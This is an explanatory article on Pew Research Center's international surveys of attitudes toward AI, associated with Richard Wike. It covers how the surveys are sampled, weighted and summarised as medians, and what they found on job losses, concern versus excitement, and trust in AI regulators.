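# Richard Wike and Pew's International Surveys of Public Views on AI

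## Who Richard Wike is and how Pew surveys many countries

Richard Wike is a political scientist who directs global attitudes research at Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation in Washington, DC. His team runs the Global Attitudes Survey, which asks samples of adults in many countries the same questions, mostly about politics and international affairs. Pew has also used its international surveys to ask whether machines will take people's jobs, whether the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) makes people more concerned or more excited, and whom they trust to regulate AI. Pew's results usually reach the public as a single percentage for a couple of dozen countries, which is easy to misread without knowing how Pew calculates it.

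Wike holds a doctorate from Emory University. The World Economic Forum's profile *Richard Wike* lists democracy, America's global image and international views of China among his subjects. Before Pew, he was a senior associate at the polling firm Greenberg Quinlan Rosner Research, where he worked with corporate and international clients, according to his Pew Research Center staff biography.

AI is a small part of Wike's work. He co-wrote Pew's 2018 report on job automation and, with Laura Silver, Moira Fagan and Jordan Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) wrote Pew's 25-country report of October 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*. Wike appears only in the acknowledgements of that report, where he is listed as director among 31 people.

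Wike appears to have said little publicly about AI. On 15 October 2025 he announced the 25-country report in a four-sentence post on the social network Bluesky. He wrote that roughly eight in ten people had heard at least a little about AI, that on balance people were more concerned than excited about it, and that concern was especially common in the United States. It was his only post about AI from January to mid-October of that year. The others dealt with Donald Trump's standing abroad, tariffs, Ukraine, free expression and discontent with democracy. He also discussed democracy on two podcasts in early 2025. When the 2026 AI report came out, it was Fagan who discussed the results with Euronews, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

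Pew is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. It describes itself as nonpartisan and nonadvocacy, and it takes no policy positions. Its finding that half of American adults are mainly concerned about AI is therefore not evidence of what Wike thinks about AI.

### From interviews to a headline number

The main finding of the 2025 report is that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. This figure comes from the Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey.

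Pew draws a separate sample in each country, usually about a thousand people meant to represent the whole adult population. Outside the United States, Poushter and colleagues drew on interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, an average of about 1,180 per country. Three outside organisations (Gallup, Langer Research Associates and the Social Research Centre) directed the interviewing. The survey mode, meaning how people give their answers, varied by country.

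| Survey mode, Spring 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Telephone | Canada, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Face to face | Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey |
| Online panel, with some answers by other means | Australia |
| American Trends Panel, online or by telephone | United States |

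A panel is a group of people who have agreed to take surveys regularly. The Australian and American panels are probability-based, which means the organisers choose at random whom to invite and people can't sign themselves up.

Since 2018 Pew has recruited for the American Trends Panel by post. It draws a random sample of households from a US Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, sends them a letter with a small advance reward, and selects the adult in each household who has the next birthday. For the March 2025 survey, 11% of the people Pew approached had responded to the recruitment survey, 73% of those it then invited had agreed to join, 35% of those who joined were still active members, and 89% of the members in the sample completed the questionnaire. The product of these rates, which Pew calls the cumulative response rate, is about 3%. Results can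 still be accurate with a rate that low, but their accuracy depends heavily on the next step.

That step is weighting, which corrects a sample where it differs from the population in known ways. People aged 18 to 29 made up 15% of the respondents in Pew's June 2025 panel survey but are about a fifth of American adults, so each of their answers has to count, on average, for more than one. According to Pew Research Center's methodology for *How People Around the World View AI*, every panel member starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of being recruited. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches benchmarks for age, gender, education, race, religion, party affiliation, internet use and several other traits, and trims the most extreme weights so that a few people cannot sway the result. Weighting corrects only for differences in these traits. If people who join survey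 panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age, education and internet habits, that difference will remain, and it could matter on a question about AI. For the other 24 countries, Pew refers readers to a database of national sample designs.

Pew asked Americans about trust in regulators in one panel survey (3,605 adults, 24 to 30 March) and about awareness of AI and feelings towards it in another (5,023 adults, 9 to 15 June). In the other countries, a single survey covered all of these subjects, so the researchers could check whether people who are excited about AI are also more inclined to trust their government to regulate it. They could not do this with two separate American samples, so they left the United States out of some analyses.

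Pew publishes the weighted percentage for each answer in each country in the topline, a table that also gives the exact question wordings. The percentages are shares of everyone in the sample, including people who gave no answer. On the concern-excitement question, 1% gave no answer in Canada and 26% in India. If the table counted only those who answered, India's "more concerned" share would be about 26% instead of 19%.

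The last step is the median. Pew puts the national percentages in order and takes the middle one. For "more concerned than excited" the 25 figures, from highest to lowest, are:

Italy 50, United States 50, Australia 49, Brazil 48, Greece 47, Canada 45, Argentina 39, Spain 39, United Kingdom 39, Poland 37, France 35, Mexico 35, **Netherlands 34**, Hungary 33, Indonesia 32, Sweden 31, Kenya 31, South Africa 30, Germany 29, Japan 28, Turkey 26, Nigeria 24, Israel 21, India 19, South Korea 16

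The thirteenth figure has twelve above it and twelve below. It belongs to the Netherlands, and it is the 34% of the headline.

The median is the figure for the middle country, so Greece (47%) and India (19%) count equally, although India has more than a hundred times as many people. India's figure could fall to zero or rise to 33% and the median would still be 34%. The headline figure is therefore not the share of all adults in the 25 countries who are mainly concerned. A rough estimate of that share, weighting each national figure by population, is about 29%. Neither number is more correct, but the weighted average largely reflects the views of Indians, who make up about two-fifths of the combined population, and Americans.

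Medians also do not add up the way ordinary percentages do. The three medians for the concern-excitement question, 34%, 42% and 16%, total 92%, but this does not mean that 8% of people gave no answer, because each median can come from a different country. The "roughly 8-in-10" in Wike's post may also be a sum of medians, since a median of 34% had heard a lot about AI and a median of 47% had heard a little, which total 81%. Adding the two answers within each country and then taking the median gives 86%, the figure for Spain. The difference hardly matters in a social media post, but it would matter to anyone comparing the 81% with another year's figure calculated the other way.

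### The Spring 2026 survey

The 2026 AI report draws on a larger survey, which covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries from February to June 2026, according to The News International. Pew described the design of the Spring 2026 survey in its methodology for an earlier report from the same round, *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026). As in 2025, Pew used national samples and a mix of telephone, face-to-face and online interviews, and the same three organisations directed the work outside the United States.

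The 2026 survey includes all 25 countries from 2025 and adds twelve places: Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which Pew treats as one. All of the new places except Chile and Singapore are middle-income by the World Bank's categories, which are based on national income per person. The 2026 median therefore covers a different and, on the whole, poorer set of countries, and part of any difference from the 2025 median may come from the new countries rather than from changes in opinion. A fair comparison over time has to use the same countries in both years or look at each country separately.

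The American answers about AI in 2026 probably come from a separate panel survey again. Pew's interviews for *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026), a report from the same spring, ended on 13 May. But Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), dated 23 July, gives results from a panel survey titled "Global AI" that ran from 22 to 28 June. A separate survey would explain why fieldwork for the AI report lasted into June. It would also mean that Americans again answered some weeks after most other respondents.

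### What can go wrong when comparing countries

Sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from surveying only some people, is the easiest problem to quantify. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or 1.4 percentage points for the 5,023 Americans surveyed in June 2025. Pew reports 1.6 because weighting reduces precision somewhat. A sample of 1,180, the average outside the United States, gives 2.9 points, or perhaps 3.3 if weighting has the same effect there. So the order of France (35%), the Netherlands (34%) and Hungary (33%) in the list above could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the United States (50%) and South Korea (16%) is too large for that. The median is less affected by sampling error than most of the country figures, since overestimates in some countries tend to offset underestimates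 in others.

The effects of survey mode are harder to measure. Some people answer a stranger at the door more politely or cautiously than they would an online form, and an interviewer may accept "don't know" where the form doesn't offer that option. In Pew's data, mode is also correlated with national wealth. All 13 countries where Pew interviewed by telephone in 2025 are high-income, but of the ten where it interviewed face to face, only Israel is. A comparison of high-income with middle-income countries is therefore largely a comparison of telephone with face-to-face interviews. Mode alone seems unlikely to produce a gap of twenty points between the two groups, but it might well produce one of three or four.

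Translation can also skew comparisons between countries, because "concerned", "excited" and "trust" do not have exact equivalents in every language. A slightly stronger word for "concerned" could move a country several places up or down the list. Pew warns that question wording can introduce error or bias. This is less of a problem when tracking changes within one country, provided Pew keeps the wording and survey mode the same from year to year.

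In Indonesia, 43% of adults had heard nothing about AI in 2025, yet only 5% gave no answer to the concern-excitement question, so more than a third of Indonesian adults said how they felt about something new to them. The preceding question described AI in one sentence as technology that learns human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Their answers are real reactions, but probably less settled than those of people in Japan or Germany, where about half had heard a lot about AI.

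Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and 37 in 2026, but neither group included China, which has about a sixth of the world's people and is one of the two leading developers of AI. In 2025 Pew asked people in all 25 countries about their trust in China and in their own government to regulate AI, but it has no answers from people in China to either question.

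## Will machines take jobs? The surveys of 2018, 2020 and 2026

Pew has asked about machines and work in three international surveys. Wike's team ran the first and the last. *In Advanced and Emerging Economies Alike, Worries About Job Automation* (Wike and Stokes, 2018) reports on the first, based on interviews with 9,670 people in nine countries between 30 April and 10 August 2018. Wike and Bruce Stokes, then Pew's director of global economic attitudes, added the United States as a tenth country, using answers from American surveys of 2015, 2016 and 2017.

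The report dates from a time when automation mostly meant factory robots. Its opening pages give the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers (more than 600 in South Korea) and compare the hourly cost of a robot with that of a German worker. The survey questions were about "robots and computers" and did not mention AI.

Interviewers first asked how likely it was that robots and computers would do much of the work humans do today within 50 years. They then asked people to suppose that machines could do this and say whether each of four consequences was likely in their own country.

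| % of adults | Machines will definitely or probably do much of today's work | Ordinary people would have a hard time finding jobs | Inequality would be much worse | Economy would be much more efficient | There would be new, better-paying jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 91 | 91 | 87 | 37 | 28 |
| Japan | 89 | 74 | 83 | 74 | 35 |
| Canada | 84 | 80 | 79 | 45 | 47 |
| Argentina | 82 | 89 | 86 | 37 | 28 |
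| Brazil | 79 | 83 | 80 | 47 | 37 |
| Poland | 79 | 75 | 67 | 61 | 37 |
| Italy | 73 | 75 | 63 | 33 | 24 |
| South Africa | 73 | 81 | 77 | 45 | 27 |
| Hungary | 66 | 74 | 70 | 52 | 32 |
| United States | 65 | not asked | 76 | 43 | 25 |

Large majorities in every country surveyed expected machines to take over much of the work, but most people were not certain of it. Greece was the only country where more than half (52%) chose "definitely", compared with 18% in both Brazil and Hungary and 15% in the United States.

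Some people also expected both good and bad consequences. In Japan, about three-quarters thought the economy would be much more efficient, and just as many thought ordinary people would struggle to find work. Almost half of Canadians expected new, better-paying jobs, but 80% expected jobs to be hard to find.

Some of the pessimism may have come mainly from bad economic conditions. WTOP's *Countries Record Varying Levels of Fear Over Automation, Study Finds* (2018) quotes Stokes as saying that Greece and South Africa had both had terrible unemployment, and that people there might see automation as one more thing keeping them out of work. He called this only "conceivable", but the survey offers some support. In Argentina, 42% of people who thought the economy was doing well expected automation to bring new, better-paying jobs, compared with 26% of those who thought it was doing badly. Wike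 and Stokes found the same link in most of the countries.

### The 2020 science survey

Pew's science researchers, not Wike's team, ran the second survey, which was separate from the Global Attitudes Survey. They conducted it in 20 places, mostly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, between October 2019 and March 2020. Two of the questions were about the past: whether the development of AI, which Pew described as computer systems designed to imitate human behaviour, had been a good or a bad thing for society, and whether using robots to automate jobs had been good or bad.

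Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that a median of 53% called AI a good thing and 33% called it a bad one. Opinion on job automation was more evenly split, with 48% calling it good and 42% bad. Views of AI were most favourable in Asia, where 72% in Singapore, 69% in South Korea and 65% in Japan said it had been good for society. In France only 37% said this, and 47% said it had been bad. Men, younger adults and people with more education were often more positive.

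These results are compatible with the much more pessimistic ones from 2018, because a person can think that automation has done more good than harm so far and still expect it to make jobs scarce over the next 50 years. Many Japanese adults probably held both views, since in 2018, 74% expected that people would have a hard time finding jobs.

### What people expected in 2026

In 2026 Pew asked people in 37 countries whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in their country over the next 20 years. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 13% not much difference and 9% more jobs, while 25% were not sure.

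Pessimists therefore outnumbered optimists by about five to one in a typical country, but they made up a little less than half the population. In the title of their report, Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert claim only that more people expect job loss than growth, which is more accurate than TechSpot's headline.

The share expecting fewer jobs was highest in Australia and South Korea (76% each) and the United States (71%). АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news summary of the report, lists the next highest shares as 68% in Greece, 61% in both Canada and the United Kingdom, and 60% in France. All seven are high-income countries, and the share was generally much lower in middle-income countries. Nigerians were split, with 27% expecting more jobs and 26% fewer, and in Thailand and the Philippines "not sure" was more common than "fewer jobs". "Fewer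 jobs" was the most common answer in the other 34 countries.

In all 37 countries, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it. АПН reports that 54% expected a wider gap in South Korea, 52% in Australia, 46% in the United States, 42% in Greece and 41% in Canada. Each figure is 20 to 26 points below the share expecting fewer jobs in the same country, so many people must expect AI to cut jobs without saying it will widen the gap. Few people expected the gap to narrow. The share was highest in Pakistan, at 24%, and was 10% or less in most countries.

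Pew also asked Americans how AI would affect the gap between rich and poor countries. Just over half (51%) expected AI to increase it, 7% expected a decrease, and a quarter were not sure.

The News International reports that in Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, Indonesia, India and Malaysia, people aged 18 to 34 were more likely than older people to expect job losses. One possible reason is that the 20-year horizon covers most of a young person's working life but falls largely after retirement for people now in their sixties.

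### Does awareness of AI explain the gap between rich and poor countries?

According to The News International, Fagan suggested that people in richer countries are gloomier about jobs because they are more likely to have heard or read a lot about AI. She pointed out that people who have heard a lot about it are more likely to think it will eliminate jobs.

Evidence supports both links in this argument. In its 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found a strong correlation between a country's income and its people's awareness of AI. TechSpot reports that in 2026 people with high awareness were more worried about jobs. It also reports that in many middle-income countries richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure.

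That last detail suggests how awareness might raise the share of people who expect job losses. People with no opinion may form one after hearing news about AI, and since most people with an opinion expect losses, that share would rise even if no optimists became pessimists.

But awareness explains the differences among rich countries poorly. АПН names nine countries where more than half of adults had heard a lot about AI: Japan, Germany, France, Australia, Singapore, Sweden, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Italy. Only Australia, the United Kingdom and France are also among the seven countries where people most often expected job losses. In the United States, only 48% had heard a lot, yet 71% expected job losses. South Korea, which tied for first place on job losses, and Greece are not among the twelve countries whose awareness figures АПН mentions.

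The larger share of people with no opinion also doesn't fully explain why Nigerians were less pessimistic. Nigerians who did have an opinion split evenly, while those with an opinion elsewhere leaned towards expecting job losses.

Evidence from Europe also points the other way. The Next Web (2026) describes a European Commission survey of 18 member states in which fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less-educated people. Less-educated people tend to have heard less about new technologies. But the two surveys may be measuring different things, because people who fear displacement often fear for their own jobs, whereas Pew asked about the number of jobs in the whole country.

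Other factors could explain part of the gap. TechSpot suggests that people in wealthy countries expect AI to take mostly white-collar jobs, which are more common there. GZERO Media (2026) reports on another international survey in which Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. It links such optimism to hopes of economic growth. If Stokes was right in 2018, people's answers about machines also depend on how they feel about their country's economy, which might help explain why Greece was near the top in both 2018 and 2026.

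Fagan's explanation is probably partly right. Awareness seems to account for some of the difference between rich and poor countries, mainly by reducing the number of people who are unsure. A direct test would compare people in rich and middle-income countries who have heard the same amount about AI and have similar levels of education. If the gap in job fears remained, something other than awareness would have to explain it.

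### Why the three surveys do not form a trend

The three surveys differ in almost every way that matters for measuring a change in opinion.

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology named | Robots and computers | AI; separately, robots that automate jobs | AI |
| Time span | Next 50 years, then consequences if machines did much of the work | The past | Next 20 years |
| Main answer options | Likely or not likely, for each consequence | Good thing or bad thing | Fewer jobs, more jobs, not much difference, not sure |
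| Places | 10, including older US data | 20 | 37 |

Only six countries appear in all three: Brazil, Canada, Italy, Japan, Poland and the United States.

In 2018, 80% of Canadians and 91% of Greeks thought that ordinary people would have a hard time finding jobs. In 2026, 61% of Canadians and 68% of Greeks expected fewer jobs. These drops of about 20 points are much more likely to come from the change in wording than from less fear of automation, since AI systems began to write, program and do office work during those years. In 2018 people had to imagine that machines already did much of the work, and then choose between "likely" and "not likely". In 2026 they had to judge whether AI would reduce jobs at all, and could choose two milder answers.

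The United States is the only country where Pew had asked the 2026 question before. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The share expecting little difference fell the most, from 14% to 10%, while the share who were not sure fell from 16% to 14%. In both years, 5% expected more jobs.

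| % of US adults expecting fewer jobs | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 61 | 73 |
| Ages 30–49 | 66 | 74 |
| Ages 50–64 | 69 | 72 |
| Ages 65 and over | 58 | 63 |
| All adults | 64 | 71 |

The 2026 figures come from 3,488 members of the American Trends Panel. If about 15% of them were under 30, as in the June 2025 panel survey, that group had roughly 500 people and a margin of error of about four points. The 12-point rise among the young is too large to be due to chance. Chance could explain the three-point rise among people aged 50 to 64 and the small differences between the three younger groups in 2026. Young Americans have therefore caught up with the middle-aged on this question but have not clearly overtaken them.

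### Expectations and actual employment

None of these surveys measured whether AI was taking jobs. In the 2026 question, Pew did not ask how many jobs people expected to disappear, so someone who expected 1% of jobs to disappear gave the same answer as someone who expected half to. The question covers the period until 2046.

The surveys don't measure AI's effect on employment, and the evidence so far from other sources is mixed. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) cites research indicating that AI causes far fewer job losses than people think. Young office workers in the United States have had trouble finding work, but Axios notes that remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners might be partly responsible.

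Smith (2026) found in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment had grown faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI, mostly because of workers without a bachelor's degree. This pattern would be unexpected if AI were already eliminating jobs across all the work it can do. But "exposed" means only that AI could affect the work, and employment in these occupations might have grown even faster without AI.

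## Are people more concerned or more excited about AI?

In its broadest question about AI, Pew asked people in spring 2025 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. They could say they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Across 25 countries, the median was 34% for more concerned, 42% for equally concerned and excited, and 16% for more excited. The national results in Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) vary widely, as this selection shows.

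| % of adults, 2025 | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 2 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 3 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

Concern exceeded excitement in 23 of the 25 countries, all but Israel and South Korea. The lead was only three points in India and four in Nigeria, which could be due to chance. In both countries, the share of people who gave no answer was much larger than the lead.

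In most of the countries, the most common answer was "equally", which is hard to interpret. Some people who chose it probably have strong hopes and strong fears. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a report on the polling company's own international survey, found excitement and nervousness almost equally common worldwide and often present in the same people. But "equally" is also the natural choice for someone with no particular feelings about AI, because Pew did not offer "neither" or "not sure". South Korea's 61% could therefore reflect ambivalence or indifference.

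### The change from 2025 to 2026

In 2026 the median for "more concerned" was 37%, three points higher than the year before, and the median for "equally" was 41%. The twelve places added in 2026 could have produced the whole increase in concern. If nobody in the original 25 countries had changed their mind, the additions could have moved the median to anywhere between 29% (if concern was low in all twelve) and 39% (if it was high in all twelve).

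There is some reason to think that concern did rise. Most of the new places are middle-income. In 2025, concern was a little lower in middle-income countries, with a median of 31% compared with 36% in high-income ones, so the additions are more likely to have lowered the median than raised it. In their 2026 report, Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert claim only "growing concern in some places", which describes individual countries and does not depend on the median. In the United States, the share rose from 50% to 52%, a change within the margin of error.

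### Who has heard of AI, and who is concerned

In 2025 a median of 34% of adults had heard a lot about AI, and 14% had heard nothing. The share who had heard a lot ranged from 53% in Japan to 12% in Kenya. In India and Kenya, fewer than half had heard anything.

Poushter and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.81 between the share of a country's people who had heard a lot about AI and its GDP per person. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, so 0.81 is very strong. South Korea is the clearest exception. It is rich, but only 21% of its people had heard a lot about AI, a slightly smaller share than in Brazil.

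Age makes a large difference to both awareness and concern. In Greece, 68% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over, and 18% of the younger group were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of the older group. Greece is an extreme case, but Poushter and colleagues found older people more concerned in most countries. The exceptions were India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey, where they found no clear difference. In many of the other countries, older people were also less likely to answer. Since Pew's percentages include people who gave no answer, the age gap among those with an opinion is probably somewhat larger than the published gap.

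Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned in some countries, including the United Kingdom, where the figures were 47% and 32%. People with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned than those with more education in about half of the countries. Pew defines "less" and "more" education differently depending on a country's income. Someone who left education after upper secondary school counts as more educated in Mexico but less educated in Germany. This makes sense for comparisons within a country, but the less-educated groups in Mexico and Germany are not equivalent.

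Concern also varies with internet use. Among Greeks who are online almost constantly, 20% were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those who go online less often. This gap is about the same size as the one between young and old Greeks, and age may explain most of it, since people who are constantly online tend to be young. Pew reports each of these differences separately, so its figures don't show how much internet use would matter among people of the same age.

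### Why awareness is linked to excitement within countries but not between them

In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, for example, 39% of them were, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Across the 25 countries, however, the share of people who had heard a lot had almost no correlation with the share who were mainly excited (−0.12). Its correlation with the share who were mainly concerned was 0.36, so if anything, countries with greater awareness were slightly more concerned.

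Both can be true because comparing people within a country holds constant several things that differ between countries. Two South Koreans with different levels of awareness, unlike a South Korean and a Japanese person, live under the same government, follow mostly the same news and answered the question in the same language.

The South Korean figures give an idea of the size of these other influences. In 2025, 21% of South Koreans had heard a lot about AI, 57% a little and 21% nothing. For the national total to come to 22% mainly excited, roughly 14% of those who had heard nothing must have been excited. Now suppose that South Koreans had heard as much about AI as the Japanese (53% a lot, 36% a little, 11% nothing) and that people at each level of awareness felt the way they do now. The share who were mainly excited would be:

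0.53 × 39% + 0.36 × 19% + 0.11 × 14% ≈ 29%

The actual figure in Japan is 16%, six points lower than in South Korea. By this estimate, Japan's greater awareness should have made excitement seven points higher there than in South Korea, but other differences between the countries outweighed that effect.

One of these differences may be age, since rich countries tend to have older populations and older people are usually more concerned. But age can't explain everything, because 47% of Americans under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with only 14% of Japanese adults in the same age group. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that people in richer countries are consistently more pessimistic about AI's impact. It also reports that the least worried countries (South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria) have little in common in income, geography or politics.

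The link across countries between awareness of AI and concern is also fragile. With only 25 countries, a correlation of 0.36 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time if there were no relationship. Part of the correlation comes from people who gave no answer. They lower the share counted as concerned, and they were most common in countries where few people had heard much about AI. Among people who did answer, the correlation falls to 0.23, and without South Korea it falls to 0.16. The correlation therefore doesn't show that learning about AI makes a population more worried.

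The link within countries also doesn't prove that learning about AI makes people excited. Enthusiasts probably read more about AI because they already like it, and young people are both better informed and more excited. Excited people can still have specific fears. In 2026, people who had heard a lot about AI were also the most likely to expect job losses.

### The United States since 2021

Pew has asked Americans six times whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. The table combines the national figures from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) with the results by age from its report on young adults.

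| Survey | More excited, all adults (%) | More concerned, all adults (%) | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 18 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| Dec 2022 | 15 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| Aug 2023 | 10 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| Aug 2024 | 11 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 10 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 9 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

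Almost all of the rise came in the eight months between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks before the December survey, and over the following months millions of people tried AI, which had been a specialist subject. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. A change in the question's wording does not explain the rise. The 2021 question began with a sentence explaining what AI does and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", but Pew had dropped both by December 2022, when the result differed from 2021's by only one point.

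The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, but it rose by 16 points among adults under 30 between 2024 and 2026 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 between 2023 and 2026. Young Americans used to be much less concerned than older Americans, as young people still were in most other countries in 2025. By 2026, a majority of young Americans were more concerned than excited.

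Party makes less difference than one might expect. In the 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned.

AI experts are much more excited about AI than the public is. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the public's answers from August 2024 with those of about 1,000 U.S. experts, whom Pew found mainly through AI conference programmes. Among the experts, 47% were more excited and 15% more concerned, compared with 11% and 51% of the public. The experts are not a random sample of their profession, but a gap this wide is unlikely to come from sampling. It fits the link between awareness and excitement, though the experts also chose to work on AI and have careers that depend on it.

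### Why Gallup found more optimism

A few days after Pew published its 2026 report, the polling company Gallup published results that seemed to contradict it. In 34 of 37 countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). In 25 of those countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18, majorities expected it to be good for their country.

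The two organisations measured different things. Someone who expects AI to make life easier but feels uneasy about how quickly it is spreading might be positive in Gallup's survey and "more concerned" in Pew's. Gallup's result on daily life also leaves out people who are unaware of AI, whereas Pew counts everyone. In South Korea, leaving out those who had heard nothing would raise the share who were mainly excited only from 22% to about 24%, but the difference could be larger in India or Kenya. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho explain that a question about AI that is clear in one country may confuse people in another.

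Pew's middle answer, "equally" concerned and excited, may matter more than either of these differences. In 20 of the 23 countries where concern led in 2025, excitement would have led if everyone who gave that answer had sided with the excited. In the other three, the United States, Italy and Brazil, the mainly concerned outnumbered everyone else who answered by just one or two points.

The effect of wording is easiest to see within a single country. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026 that used random samples. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, which can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked its own panel the same question, 3% agreed.

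In all five surveys, more Americans were negative about AI than positive, but the margin depended heavily on the question. In Pew's survey, 52% were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited, so 85% of those who took a side were negative. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, so 62% of those who took a side were negative. That is 23 points lower than in Pew's survey, although timing and Quinnipiac's use of telephone interviews may explain some of the difference.

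A 23-point shift would reverse the result in many countries, though it did not in the United States. If the same shift applied to Pew's 2025 results everywhere, positive views would lead in about 17 of the 25 countries instead of two. This estimate is rough because people in other countries may not respond to wording as Americans do. Still, it suggests that differences in the questions could explain much of the contrast between Pew's and Gallup's results. The choice of countries could explain some of the rest, because the two sets of 37 may not be the same.

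Other international survey results also depend on the question asked. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of its annual AI report, states that 59% of people surveyed worldwide in 2025 thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024. Anxiety about AI also rose over the same period.

Pew and Gallup agree more closely on which countries are most worried. The 2026 Pew report describes concern as especially widespread in high-income countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high worry in Western ones. According to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy countries where many people use AI every day tended to be more fearful about the future. The ranking of countries therefore seems more dependable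 than any claim that the world as a whole is concerned or optimistic.

### Fear of catastrophe

Pew asked about AI in daily life, so its results are a poor guide to how many people fear that AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Roser reports that when Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The total, 73%, is well above the 52% who were mainly concerned in Pew's June survey. If both figures are right, at least a fifth of Americans have some fear for human survival but are not mainly concerned about AI in daily life.

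The 73% figure also calls for caution because Quinnipiac asked only how concerned people were about a possible threat, and people may say they are "somewhat concerned" about something they consider very unlikely. But people outside the United States have such fears too. In the international poll that GZERO Media described in June 2026, many people named AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot but worries about losing control of more advanced systems could reasonably choose any of Pew's three answers.

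## Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union (EU) and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much or not at all, or say they were not sure. Pew counts the first two answers as trust. The medians were 55% for people's own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

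The question did not define "regulate" or "effectively". A Mexican asked about China might think of China's rules for its own companies or its influence on global rules. Someone who distrusts a government on AI may expect it to do too little or too much, so distrust does not necessarily mean wanting stricter laws.

This selection from the topline that Pew Research Center published shows how widely the answers varied.

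| % who trust each to regulate AI, 2025 | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Israel | 72 | 54 | 70 | 22 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| Turkey | 60 | 36 | 23 | 32 |
| Hungary | 56 | 56 | 56 | 43 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
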